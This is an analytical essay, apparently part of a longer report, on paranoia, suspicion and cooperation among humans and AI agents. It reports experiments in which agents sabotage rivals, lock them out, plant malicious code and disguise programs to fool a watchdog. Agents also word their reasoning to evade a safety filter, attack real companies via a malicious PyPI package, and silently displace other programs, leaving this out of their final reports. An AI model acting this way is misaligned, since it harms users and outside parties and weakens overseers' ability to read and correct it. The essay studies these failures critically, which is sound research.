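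In Barnby and colleagues' model, this comes from three tendencies. People with higher paranoia expected more harmful intent before the game began. They were less certain how closely a partner's actions reflected the partner's intentions. And when the partner's behavior changed, they were more inclined to attribute the change to self-interest. Someone who thinks this way can watch an unfair partner become fair and conclude that the partner is now less greedy but just as hostile.

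The same people also did a card task with one change halfway through. Those with higher paranoia won slightly more than others before the change and less after it, so they weren't simply poor learners. They also switched cards more often after wins. Across the whole task, this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and other factors, but it remained after the change. People who chose cards more erratically also tended to expect more harmful intent from their partner (a correlation of 0.16). Barnby and colleagues conclude that paranoia involves a general uncertainty that takes longer to resolve but affects social judgments unevenly.

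### Seeing a chase

Paranoia might also begin before any reasoning about motives, if some people literally see more intentions than others. Castiello, Ongchoco and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Communications Psychology*. The study had 623 participants (Dolan, 2025, *Paranoia and teleological thinking tied to “social hallucinations” in vision*). They watched discs moving on a screen. In some displays one disc (the "wolf") chased another (the "sheep") among several distractors, and in others there was no chase.

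People with higher paranoia and people prone to teleological thinking were both more likely to report a chase when there was none. Teleological thinking here means seeing a purpose in events that have none, such as a lost internet connection. In later experiments, participants had to pick out the wolf (the chasing disc) or the sheep (the disc being chased) and say how confident they were. People who scored high on either trait were worse at identifying the discs, and when there was no chase they were more confident in their wrong answers. The researchers call these experiences social hallucinations.

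In an exploratory analysis that separated the two traits, paranoia was associated with particular trouble finding the sheep (the chased disc), and teleological thinking with trouble finding the wolf (the chaser). This is curious because viewers in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* were better at identifying the chased disc than the chaser. The lead author's account, *Paranoid and Teleological Thinking give rise to distinct Social Hallucinations in Vision*, suggests that paranoid people may see more victims of chasing.

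That account places the problem in perception rather than reasoning. The confident errors fit this, since people who were only guessing should have been less sure. But a person who expects threats might see more of them, as in the experiments with walking figures under "Do people infer hidden agents too readily?". Dolan notes that the study can't rule this out. The participants were also not patients, and seeing one disc chase another is different from believing that somebody is hunting you.

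### Which explanation fits best?

| Explanation | Source of the error | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Too little theory of mind | Difficulty understanding others | Poor results against deceptive partners |
| Too much mentalizing depth | Assuming that others are very strategic | Poor results mainly against simple partners |
| General learning | Overreacting to apparent change | Erratic choices even when no partner is involved |
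| Expectation of harm | A strong prior for harmful intent | More blame for malice, but not for selfishness |
| Perception | Seeing intentional movement | Confident false alarms in simple displays |

More replications support the general learning account than any other. In *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis*, some participants chose among three potential collaborators instead of three decks. People with high paranoia switched more after wins in both versions. In *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals*, 831 people chose among decks and 707 among collaborators, and the social framing again did not change their beliefs about the task.

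The collaborators, however, worked just like the card decks, except that they had faces. Barnby and colleagues object that such tasks may measure how people observe others rather than how they interact with them. The deck version may also have a social element. Barnby and colleagues cite a study in which people with higher paranoia were more likely to believe that the card task was sabotaging them on purpose. Their erratic choices could therefore be a result of paranoia rather than a cause of it.

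The switching may not be specific to paranoia either. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* found it again in people with high paranoia, but also in people with strong delusion-like convictions that weren't paranoid. A general learning problem might explain why someone holds strange beliefs, but not why those beliefs are about enemies. *Rethinking Social Cognition in Light of Psychosis* points out that psychotic delusions and hallucinations mostly involve imaginary social agents, such as spies, neighbors or angels, and much less often impersonal events.

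Other findings suggest that paranoia has a specifically social component. In *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity*, researchers measured people's brain activity while they listened to a story. In two of the regions examined, listeners with higher paranoia responded more strongly to socially ambiguous moments, but not to the rest of the story. In *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, people with higher paranoia suspected a partner of competitive or harmful intentions even when the partner would have had to pay to act on them.

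Some research also suggests that paranoid people have a stronger prior expectation of harm, rather than a stronger reaction to threats. In *Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking*, Saalfeld, Ramadan and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments with 2,030 people in total. Participants attributed more harmful intent to an ambiguous action when the other person had higher status or opposite political views. People who were already paranoid attributed more harmful intent throughout, but these threats increased their attributions no more than other people's.

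The evidence from people therefore supports explaining paranoia by a strong expectation of harm, together with some general difficulty in handling change. Both can be true, since someone who sees too much change has more to explain, and expecting harm leads them to attribute more of it to enemies. However, nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and much of it comes from people without a diagnosis. Excessive mentalizing depth has the most precise theory but the least direct evidence, because Alon and colleagues demonstrated it only in simulated agents.

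### What the simulations imply for AI

Alon and colleagues say that theory of mind in artificial agents needs careful calibration, because badly calibrated agents will reach false conclusions and lose reward, and they see implications for AI safety. An earlier workshop version by Alon, Schulz and colleagues, *Between prudence and paranoia*, also relates the results to AI safety. But the simulated players were small planning programs whose possible beliefs the researchers had written by hand, not language models. The section "What do current AI agents conclude when their work is disturbed?" covers hostile inferences by language models.

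Making an agent reason less deeply wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, gave shallow agents an alarm that goes off when a partner's behavior departs from what they expect. The agent then stops relying on its model of the partner and acts defensively, even if it doesn't understand the trick. For example, it may leave the game even if it loses something in the short term. A more sophisticated partner therefore has less to gain from manipulating it. In two simulated games, the alarm reduced exploitation and made outcomes more equal, and the researchers suggest that similar systems might help prevent AI agents from deceiving people or one another.

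They also warn that such an alarm could explain some human suspicion. If it is too sensitive, it will signal deception where there is none, even in someone who doesn't think deeply about other minds. A coding agent could make the same mistake without imagining a clever opponent, by treating each change it failed to predict as a sign of deception.

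## What do current AI agents conclude when their work is disturbed?

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment that put language models in a similar position to the coding agent on the shared server, except that other agents really were undoing their work. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked from separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Each copy had to migrate the same backend, the part of a service that runs on a server, from Python to a different language, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change, so a copy that installed its own version displaced another's. None of them knew about the others at the start. The researchers observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

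Anthropic says little about how the agents first noticed each other, but the reasoning it quotes includes some of the traces they had found. A copy of Mythos Preview mentioned two other user accounts on the server, u2 and u3. A copy of Opus 4.6 referred to a watchdog (a program that keeps another program in place) that was guarding the TypeScript version.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were interfering on purpose. They began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work, a pattern Anthropic calls a multiagent turf war. Their methods became more aggressive over time. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping rival programs, and planted malicious code that seemed to belong to another agent.

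Some agents hesitated. The copy of Mythos Preview considered removing the other accounts' administrator rights and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this risk against an endless series of replacements that would make the service unusable.

### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one agent refused to take further part, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way out. The remaining runs ended without a resolution.

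| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all, with dozens unresolved after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by a lockout that later gave way to a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in truce, sometimes after a lockout |

All but two or three of the 120 Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in truce. A run counted as a truce even if one agent first locked the others out and then let them back in, so these runs weren't necessarily peaceful. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out first, and that a more capable model can resort to force sooner.

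Agents reached a truce when they recognized that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these runs they apologized in commit messages or text files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity", while it had itself behaved badly by running a hidden program.

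In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest backend. In one run, the Rust copy expected Rust to win and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to pick favorable measures. The Go and TypeScript copies lost, accepted the result and gave up their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, objects that the agents settled this among themselves and that two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for.

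### Right about the rivals, wrong about their motives

The agents were largely right. Other agents were present and undoing their work, and at least some copies had worked out which accounts were involved and which language a rival was using. They were wrong about the last of the five questions contained in "Who did this?", which is whether the other agent's goal has anything to do with them. The Go copy would have replaced any backend that wasn't in Go, whoever had written it.

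More replacements couldn't have corrected this mistake, since a rival with a conflicting task would make them as reliably as one that wanted to obstruct. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent thinks its rival is 90% likely to have a conflicting task and 10% likely to be obstructive, and then finds its account disabled. If an obstructive rival would do this 40% of the time and a rival with a conflicting task only 2% of the time, the probability of obstruction rises to 69%, just above the 67% threshold for a lockout in the earlier example. But suppose the agent had stopped the rival's programs an hour before. A rival with a conflicting task might then disable the account in self-defense, say 30% of the time, which makes the probability of obstruction only 13%. An agent that ignores its own attack will therefore think it has grounds to retaliate, and so will a rival that ignores its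 own. Coding agents can easily make this error, since they sometimes lose track of what they did earlier in a long session.

By this stage the agents are obstructing each other on purpose, so a belief that was false at first has become true. Similarly, the learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting against a partner who would have cooperated.

Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. This would be too little theory of mind, whereas Alon and colleagues attribute paranoia to mentalizing too deeply. Yet these agents could predict a rival's behavior quite well when it was useful to them. The copy of Opus 4.6 that knew about the TypeScript watchdog planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the watchdog would leave it alone. The agent had worked out what the watchdog would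 check, but the quoted plan does not mention why another agent might have wanted TypeScript.

The experiment can't show that the agents are generally too suspicious, because every run contained real rivals. Researchers would also need runs in which only a configuration tool like Puppet automatically undid the work, and others with a real saboteur. If the agents assumed obstruction equally often in every kind of run, their assumption would have little to do with the evidence.

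### A conflict by design

The researchers gave the agents incompatible tasks and enough administrator rights to lock each other out. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the experiment shows how such a conflict develops but not how often one starts. The post also notes that Anthropic tested only its own models and published no formal paper or code.

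TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* quotes three people from the security industry. Seemant Sehgal, who heads BreachLock, calls conflict "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing goals and the means to act on them. Kevin Surace, who heads the company Token, says the lesson is not that AI has suddenly become evil. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, addresses inference most directly. He thinks two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. These are opinions about Anthropic's results, not new evidence, and companies that sell security products benefit when customers worry about such incidents.

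The three agents in a run were also identical. If one copy concludes from a replaced backend that someone is obstructing it, the other two probably will too, and all three will start defending themselves. Other experiments in the report found that copies of a model often made the same choices (see "When does detecting a co-actor lead to cooperation?"). A mixed group might include an agent that stops and asks its user, giving the others less to retaliate against. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

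### An accident in a shared workspace

Agents have also fought without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months before the experiment, describes a case the company found while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5. Several agents were assigned math problems, but a fault in the software that started them caused some to share a working directory, files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service.

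Many of the agents stopped the others' processes and tried to protect their own. They disguised processes, started decoys and left scripts running to remove duplicates. Their math problems didn't conflict, and no agent needed another to fail. They competed only for shared resources, which partly answers the objection that a turf war needs incompatible tasks.

Some of the agents missed the co-actors and wrongly blamed a guardrail for stopping their processes. They thought this automatic safety filter was scanning their private reasoning for keywords, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

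The mistake is understandable, since an AI model has probably read a great deal about safety filters and has less reason to expect a copy of itself in its own directory. But the agents could have tested their theory. Disguising a process's name might protect it from a rival as well as from a filter, so the process's survival wouldn't show which one was responsible. Rewording their reasoning could help only against a filter that reads reasoning, so if processes kept dying after that change, the agents had evidence against the guardrail. Anthropic doesn't report that any of them used it that way. The error was also harmful because people monitor these models partly by reading their reasoning, and disguised wording makes that harder.

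Anthropic found only this instance in all the internal use it monitored, and describes such events as even rarer than the other problems it had found in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. But most of the monitored agents presumably had a directory to themselves and couldn't have encountered a rival, so the overall rate is a poor measure of the risk to agents that do share a workspace. Estimating that risk would require knowing how often agents shared a directory without conflict.

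### Would it help to know about the others?

Anthropic's experiment had no control condition in which the three agents knew about each other from the start, so it can't show how much of the sabotage came from their ignorance. Two other studies give some indication, though neither repeats the experiment with informed agents.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each of 4 to 16 agents a different user's jobs to run on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. The agents knew about one another and could exchange messages or stop one another's jobs. The researchers counted how often agents stopped others' jobs without agreement or notice. The GPT and Qwen models did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Although Sonnet 5, one of the tested models, judged whether the agents had obtained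 consent, the large difference suggests that sabotage isn't limited to Claude models and that at least one newer Claude model avoids it in this setting.

Agents in this study didn't necessarily stop someone else's job out of suspicion. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher on the total value of completed work than runs of the same scenario without them. An agent could have stopped a trivial job to make room for an important one, although the trivial job's owner would still have found that it had ended for no apparent reason.

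The rivals in *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) were not hostile. In each of the 268 test cases, an ordinary program was already using something the agent needed, such as a disk, a network port or a meeting room. *ClashBench* tested 17 models from six families in three harnesses, which are the programs that let a model read files and execute commands.

The agents deliberately interfered with the existing program in 57.1% of runs. In 44.5%, the agent completed its task and the existing program's task failed. The rate of such takeovers ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in the Claude Code harness. Agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and interfered in 68.5% of those, compared with 36.1% of the rest. This doesn't show that noticing a conflict makes agents more aggressive, because an agent usually has to find out which program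 is holding a resource before it can remove that program.

In one case, the version-control program Git reported that another process was holding a lock, a small file meant to keep other processes from interfering. The agent wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again" and deleted it, treating evidence of a co-actor at work as a leftover file. In another case, an agent that needed a room for a client meeting canceled a team's recurring meeting, then reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations.

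Xie and colleagues then added a sentence telling the agent that the environment was shared and asking it not to affect existing work. Deliberate interference fell by only about 7 percentage points, to 49.9%, and the share of runs in which agents recognized the conflict rose by about 1 point. The instruction made agents somewhat more willing to leave the other task alone or ask the user, but not knowing that the environment was shared can't have been the main problem. When the researchers instead told the agents that they could stop local processes if necessary, interference rose by about 8 points.

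*ClashBench* is a stress test in which every case contains a conflict, and most combinations of case and settings were run only once. Another language model judged whether interference was deliberate, and a manual check of 50 cases agreed with 98% of its judgments. The study still weakens the idea that the agents in the turf war fought out of paranoia. If agents so often push aside a harmless program that they have correctly identified, the agents in Anthropic's experiment may have sabotaged their rivals mainly to finish their tasks. Assuming that the rivals were obstructing them on purpose might then have made the conflict worse without starting it.

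In 31.9% of the successful deliberate takeovers, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. If the coding agent's process dies on a server it shares with agents like these, it should consider a neutral agent with another task a more likely cause than it otherwise might. It should not take silence as a sign of malice, since an agent that only wanted the disk space may also give no explanation.

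### Hidden testers

An AI agent's unseen co-actors may also include a researcher who is testing it by planting a file or arranging a conflict. In the turf war, researchers had assigned the contradictory tasks, so the best explanation of the replaced backends included them.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 considered this possibility somewhat more often than many recent Claude models and could identify many tests when asked. It also sometimes reasoned about how a grader would score its work. The company's researchers detected this reasoning in the network's internal activity, but the model almost never put it into words. The reasoning was more common in training tasks whose graders the model could exploit, so the model had some evidence for its suspicion.

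When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, its behavior didn't change dramatically. They take this as a sign that the awareness wasn't hiding very bad behavior in the settings they tested, but they acknowledge that different measures of evaluation awareness gave inconsistent results. Unspoken suspicions are a particular problem for experiments like the turf war, because the agents' written reasoning may not show whether they thought the rivals were part of a test.

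Models can also suspect a test when they are dealing with the real world. In a later assessment, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

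Mythos 5 had good reason at first to conclude that it was in a simulation, because that was in its instructions. As an invented example, suppose it began with a 99% probability of a simulation and then saw ten independent signs of the real internet, each twice as likely there as in a simulation. Together the signs multiply the odds by 1,024, raising the probability that the internet is real from 1% to 91%. But an agent that weighs each new sign against its original 99% and ignores the earlier signs will estimate a 98% probability of a simulation all ten times.

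Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that an output came from a real system. Part of that difference may be justified, because a model whose instructions rule out internet access should need stronger evidence that it is online. The researchers also reran the incident with the transcript edited to make it clearer that the internet was real, which gives better evidence of bias. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. During the original incident, it had noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

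Even a 98% probability of a simulation wouldn't have justified the attack, because it leaves a 2% chance that the companies are real. If harming real companies is 100 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, then by the threshold formula the agent should stop once that chance exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It stopped attacking when it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it continued. Opus 4.7 recognized its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked significantly less often, so this model's beliefs about its situation did affect its behavior.

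Anthropic first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about their beliefs based only on what they wrote. The same caution applies to the turf war, where the assumption of deliberate obstruction may have been a reason the agents gave for sabotage and not its cause. Researchers could test this by pausing runs just before the first sabotage, inserting a note that explains the other agents' tasks, and letting the runs continue. If sabotage became much rarer, the belief that the obstruction was deliberate was probably one of its causes.

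The turf war and the PyPI incident also involved opposite errors. Agents in the turf war wrongly inferred that others meant to obstruct them, while Mythos 5 in the PyPI incident dismissed signs that real people would be affected. A general tendency to see too many agents would explain only the first error. Both conclusions, however, let the model continue its task by making retaliation or an attack seem acceptable. Anthropic attributes the security incidents to "biased reasoning", which it defines as selectively interpreting evidence to justify one's actions. Whether the turf war has the same origin is an open question.

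This error is hard to test for because any safe test has to be a simulation. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results don't establish what these models would do on the real internet.

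### Agents that trust too easily

Agents can also misjudge others by trusting them too much. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents in February 2026, giving them their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, accepted false identities or passed unsafe practices on to other agents.

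In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email setup, a drastic step she had twice approved, and lost access to its own mail. Its owner hadn't asked for any of this. Someone who found only the broken mail program might have suspected a fault or an attack rather than an agent trying to do what another person had asked.

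This study can't show how common such failures are, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and report examples rather than rates. They also gave the agents wider access than the software's security advice recommends. But the agents behaved differently from those in the turf war. The agents in this study rarely used the functions that would have let them work unprompted, and they readily asked people for detailed instructions. Opus 4.6 ran two of these agents and was also one of the two models that escalated most persistently in Anthropic's experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents on Discord talked regularly with people, while those in the turf war each had a long task to finish and nobody in the conversation to ask.

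## When does detecting a co-actor lead to cooperation?

Two agents that have noticed each other may both gain by leaving each other's work alone, but each may hold back for fear that the other will attack. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a less valuable hare alone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use this game to explain how countries that both prefer peace can end up at war.

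Suppose the coding agent shares its server with one other agent. Each can either accommodate the other by leaving it enough memory and not touching its files, or fight it by stopping its processes and locking it out. The table shows the coding agent's points, and the other agent is scored the same way.

| Coding agent | Other agent accommodates | Other agent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodates | 3 | 0 |
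| Fights | 2 | 1 |

If the other agent accommodates with probability p, accommodating earns the coding agent 3p on average. Fighting earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Accommodating is therefore better if p is above 1/2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Here, an agent does better by fighting only if the other agent is likely to fight, so the only reason to fight is fear that the other will. But if each agent is certain that the other will fight, both fight, and neither can do better by stopping alone.

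### How an accident becomes a conflict

Suppose both agents start with p = 0.6, so both accommodate. Then the other agent uses too much memory and one of the coding agent's processes dies. An accommodating agent causes such a disturbance by accident in 30% of hours, and a fighting agent causes one in 90%. The coding agent's new estimate that the other is accommodating is

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.54 = 1/3

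Accommodating would now earn the coding agent 1 point on average and fighting would earn it 1.33, so it fights. The other agent finds its own processes stopped, makes the same calculation and fights back. After this second disturbance, the coding agent's estimate falls to 1/7. As in the turf war, the suspicion has come true, although neither agent wanted a conflict.

If accidents happen independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one of two accommodating agents suffers one in the first hour. A quiet hour is seven times as likely with an accommodating agent as with a fighting one (70% against 10%), so it raises the estimated probability that the other agent is accommodating from 0.6 to 0.91. An accident after that would lower the estimate only to 0.78, and a second to 0.54, which is still high enough to avoid conflict. An accident that starts a conflict between strangers may therefore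 not start one between agents that have already worked side by side for a quiet hour.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that lead to such conflicts. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or is able to do. Misperception is a mistaken view of what it did. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side has perceived. On the server, the other agent doesn't know that it killed a process, so the coding agent's attack seems unprovoked.

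In a repeated version of the model, the two sides take turns moving first. If both can see how each move was perceived, two peaceful sides eventually recognize each other and stay at peace. If only the side that perceived a move knows how it was perceived, one mistake can cause permanent conflict, and such conflict can remain fairly likely even when mistakes are very rare. By this reasoning, it would help if both agents recorded the disturbances they suffered in a shared log, because the other agent could then see that the coding agent had mistaken an accident for an attack.

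Seeing a move before responding to it also helps if mistakes are rare. Suppose the other agent waits for the coding agent's move and responds in kind. It always recognizes an attack, but mistakes an accommodating move for an attack with probability m. Attacking then earns the coding agent 1 point. Accommodating earns it 3 unless the other agent misreads the move or would have fought anyway. Accommodating is therefore the better choice if the probability that the other agent is peaceful exceeds 1 / (3 × (1 − m)). This threshold is 35% if m is 5%, and 48% if m is 30%. If m is more than a third, the coding agent must be more confident that the other agent is peaceful than it would need to be if both moved at the same time.

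The repeated model assumes that each side cares only about its immediate result. An agent that looks further ahead has a reason to hold back, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain using an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. If the coding agent accommodates for another hour after the first accident, it gives up a third of a point on average. If the other agent is peaceful (probability 1/3), this may preserve the peace, and an hour of peace is worth 2 points more than an hour of conflict. Holding back is then worthwhile even if the agents share the server for only one more hour after that, provided the coding agent has learned by then which kind of agent it is dealing with.

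Conflicts can also end because people forget how they began. In the model in *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), each generation has limited information about the past. After a long conflict, people conclude that it probably started by mistake and is weak evidence of the other side's intentions, so they try cooperating again. A coding agent that has lost the beginning of its session could reason the same way.

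### When is a message credible?

The other agent might write, "I didn't mean to stop your process, and I'll leave your work alone." If an accommodating agent is three times as likely to send this message as a fighting one, it raises the coding agent's estimate that the other agent is accommodating from 1/3 back to 0.6, which is high enough for peace to resume. After a second disturbance, the same message would raise the estimate only from 1/7 to 1/3, which is too low.

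The message isn't obviously more likely to come from an accommodating agent, because anyone can write it. Economists call such messages cheap talk, since they cost nothing to send, aren't binding and can't be checked. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a promise self-committing if the sender would want to keep it once the receiver believed it. They call it self-signaling if the sender would want the receiver to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

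A promise to accommodate is self-committing, because an agent that expects the other to accommodate gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by fighting. But it isn't self-signaling, because an agent that plans to fight also gains if the coding agent believes the promise, getting 2 instead of 1. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a promise is therefore not credible. If agents that plan to fight make the promise as often as those that plan to accommodate, the coding agent's estimate should stay at 1/3.

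Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument had merit but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's claim with people playing a variant of the stag hunt. The players mostly failed to coordinate without messages, but coordinated well when the sender wrote the message before choosing a move.

Talk may work by changing what frightened agents do, even if it doesn't reveal who is hostile. Suppose the 2/3 probability of a fight combines a 1/3 chance that the other agent would attack anyone with a 1/3 chance that it would fight only out of fear. Every kind of agent would promise to accommodate, so the promise doesn't show which kind sent it. But a frightened agent that expects the coding agent to believe its promise has a reason to keep it. The probability that the other agent accommodates then rises to 2/3, so the coding agent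 should accommodate too.

The sender can also make its message more convincing by giving up points to send it. For an accommodating agent, being believed is worth 2 points, because it brings peace (3) instead of conflict (1). For an agent that will fight anyway, it is worth only 1 point. If sending the message loses the sender 1.5 points, only an accommodating agent benefits from sending it. In some of the turf war's truces, agents removed their own malicious code, but this is weak evidence of their intentions because an agent that can rewrite such a script in seconds gives up very little by deleting it. Restoring a rival's administrator rights is more convincing, since the rival could use them to lock the sender out.

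Talk helps less when both sides want an agreement but each wants a different one. Farrell and Rabin describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a different plan, they still haven't agreed where to go. The agents in the turf war had a similar problem. Each had to use a different programming language, so announcing their goals couldn't settle which language to use.

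### Liars and lone dissenters

An agent can make the mistake of believing every message, which makes it easy to exploit, or of believing none, which leaves it unable to end a conflict by talking. Anthropic tested both errors in its August 2026 study of agent groups.

In one test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

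The other test required agents to trust a lone dissenter. Groups of four agents discussed two options, for example in a hiring decision, and then voted. The facts they shared favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. The other models did worse than chance because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so these groups didn't fail for lack of reasoning ability.

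Anthropic points out that making agents more skeptical would protect them from liars but make them ignore dissenters even more. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, though, so an agent can apparently resist liars and still listen to dissenters if it judges each report by how well it fits the others. The lying scout was fairly easy to catch because it lied at a steady rate from the start. An enemy on a server could send accurate messages until a lie would help it most.

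### Cooperation through traces

Agents can also cooperate without exchanging messages, or even knowing about each other. This is called stigmergy, a term the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites build. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes it as work that leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work by the same agent or by others.

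Termites build an orderly nest together, although each seems to work on its own. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau) reports Grassé's finding that termites coordinate mostly by responding to the nest. A certain arrangement of material prompts a termite to add to it, and the new arrangement prompts the next addition, by the same termite or another.

The same mechanism works for an insect that builds alone. One solitary wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and the result of each stage prompts the next. When an experimenter made a hole in the neck of a nearly finished funnel, the wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel on top of the first. The hole looked like the entrance where a funnel normally begins. The wasp could respond to the hole without working out who had made it, but the second funnel was useless.

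Scientists still disagree about which traces guide termites. Computer models often assume that termites mark building material with a "cement pheromone", but Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, consider the experimental evidence weak. They gave termites unmarked pellets to build with on a disk of damp clay that had two small pillars. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk but put them down mainly on the pillar tips and along the disk's edge. When the researchers replaced the pillars with a thin wall, pellets collected at the ends of its top edge in 7 of 11 experiments. These ends were no higher than the rest of the edge, but they were more sharply curved. Water evaporates faster from curved surfaces, and the termites probably sense that. So a trace can coordinate work even if no agent left it as a signal.

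Programmers have used the same idea for decades. *CodeCRDT* (2025) traces it from "blackboard" systems, in which programs solve a problem by adding to a shared record, to Linda, a 1980s system in which programs coordinate through shared memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as examples among language-model agents.

Traces can coordinate such agents better than conversation does. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026), agents scheduled meetings in a limited number of rooms. In one version, they edited a shared schedule, each part of which was scored for faults such as double bookings. They proposed changes to the worst parts, and the system applied only those that improved the score. This solved 48.5% of the scheduling problems, compared with 11.1% when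 agents discussed the schedule and 1.5% when a manager assigned the work. The score may explain much of the difference, though, because the agents that talked had no such score for choosing among their proposals.

Traces help only agents that can interpret them. In the simulations in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), agents with their own memory but no traces scored 69% higher than agents with neither. Agents with traces but no memory did no better than agents with neither, at least when there were few agents in the area.

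### A shared notebook

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem et al., 2026) tested whether language models would cooperate through traces they left, without being told that other agents were present. In each run, four copies of a model received short arithmetic problems and a place to store notes, described to each as part of its own workspace. Two of the problems were halves of one calculation. For example, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34), another had to add up the digits of 659838 (39), and both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326. Neither had the other's number, so they could succeed only if the stored notes were shared and they used each other's results.

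Two researchers at the same university built separate versions of the experiment. The table shows how many times in 50 runs both agents gave the right answer when the model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Condition | Original version | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notes, with an instruction to check the workspace again before answering | 49 | 47 |
| Private notes, same instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Shared notes, without that instruction | 1 | 0 |
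| Shared notes that already contained both halves | 50 | 50 |

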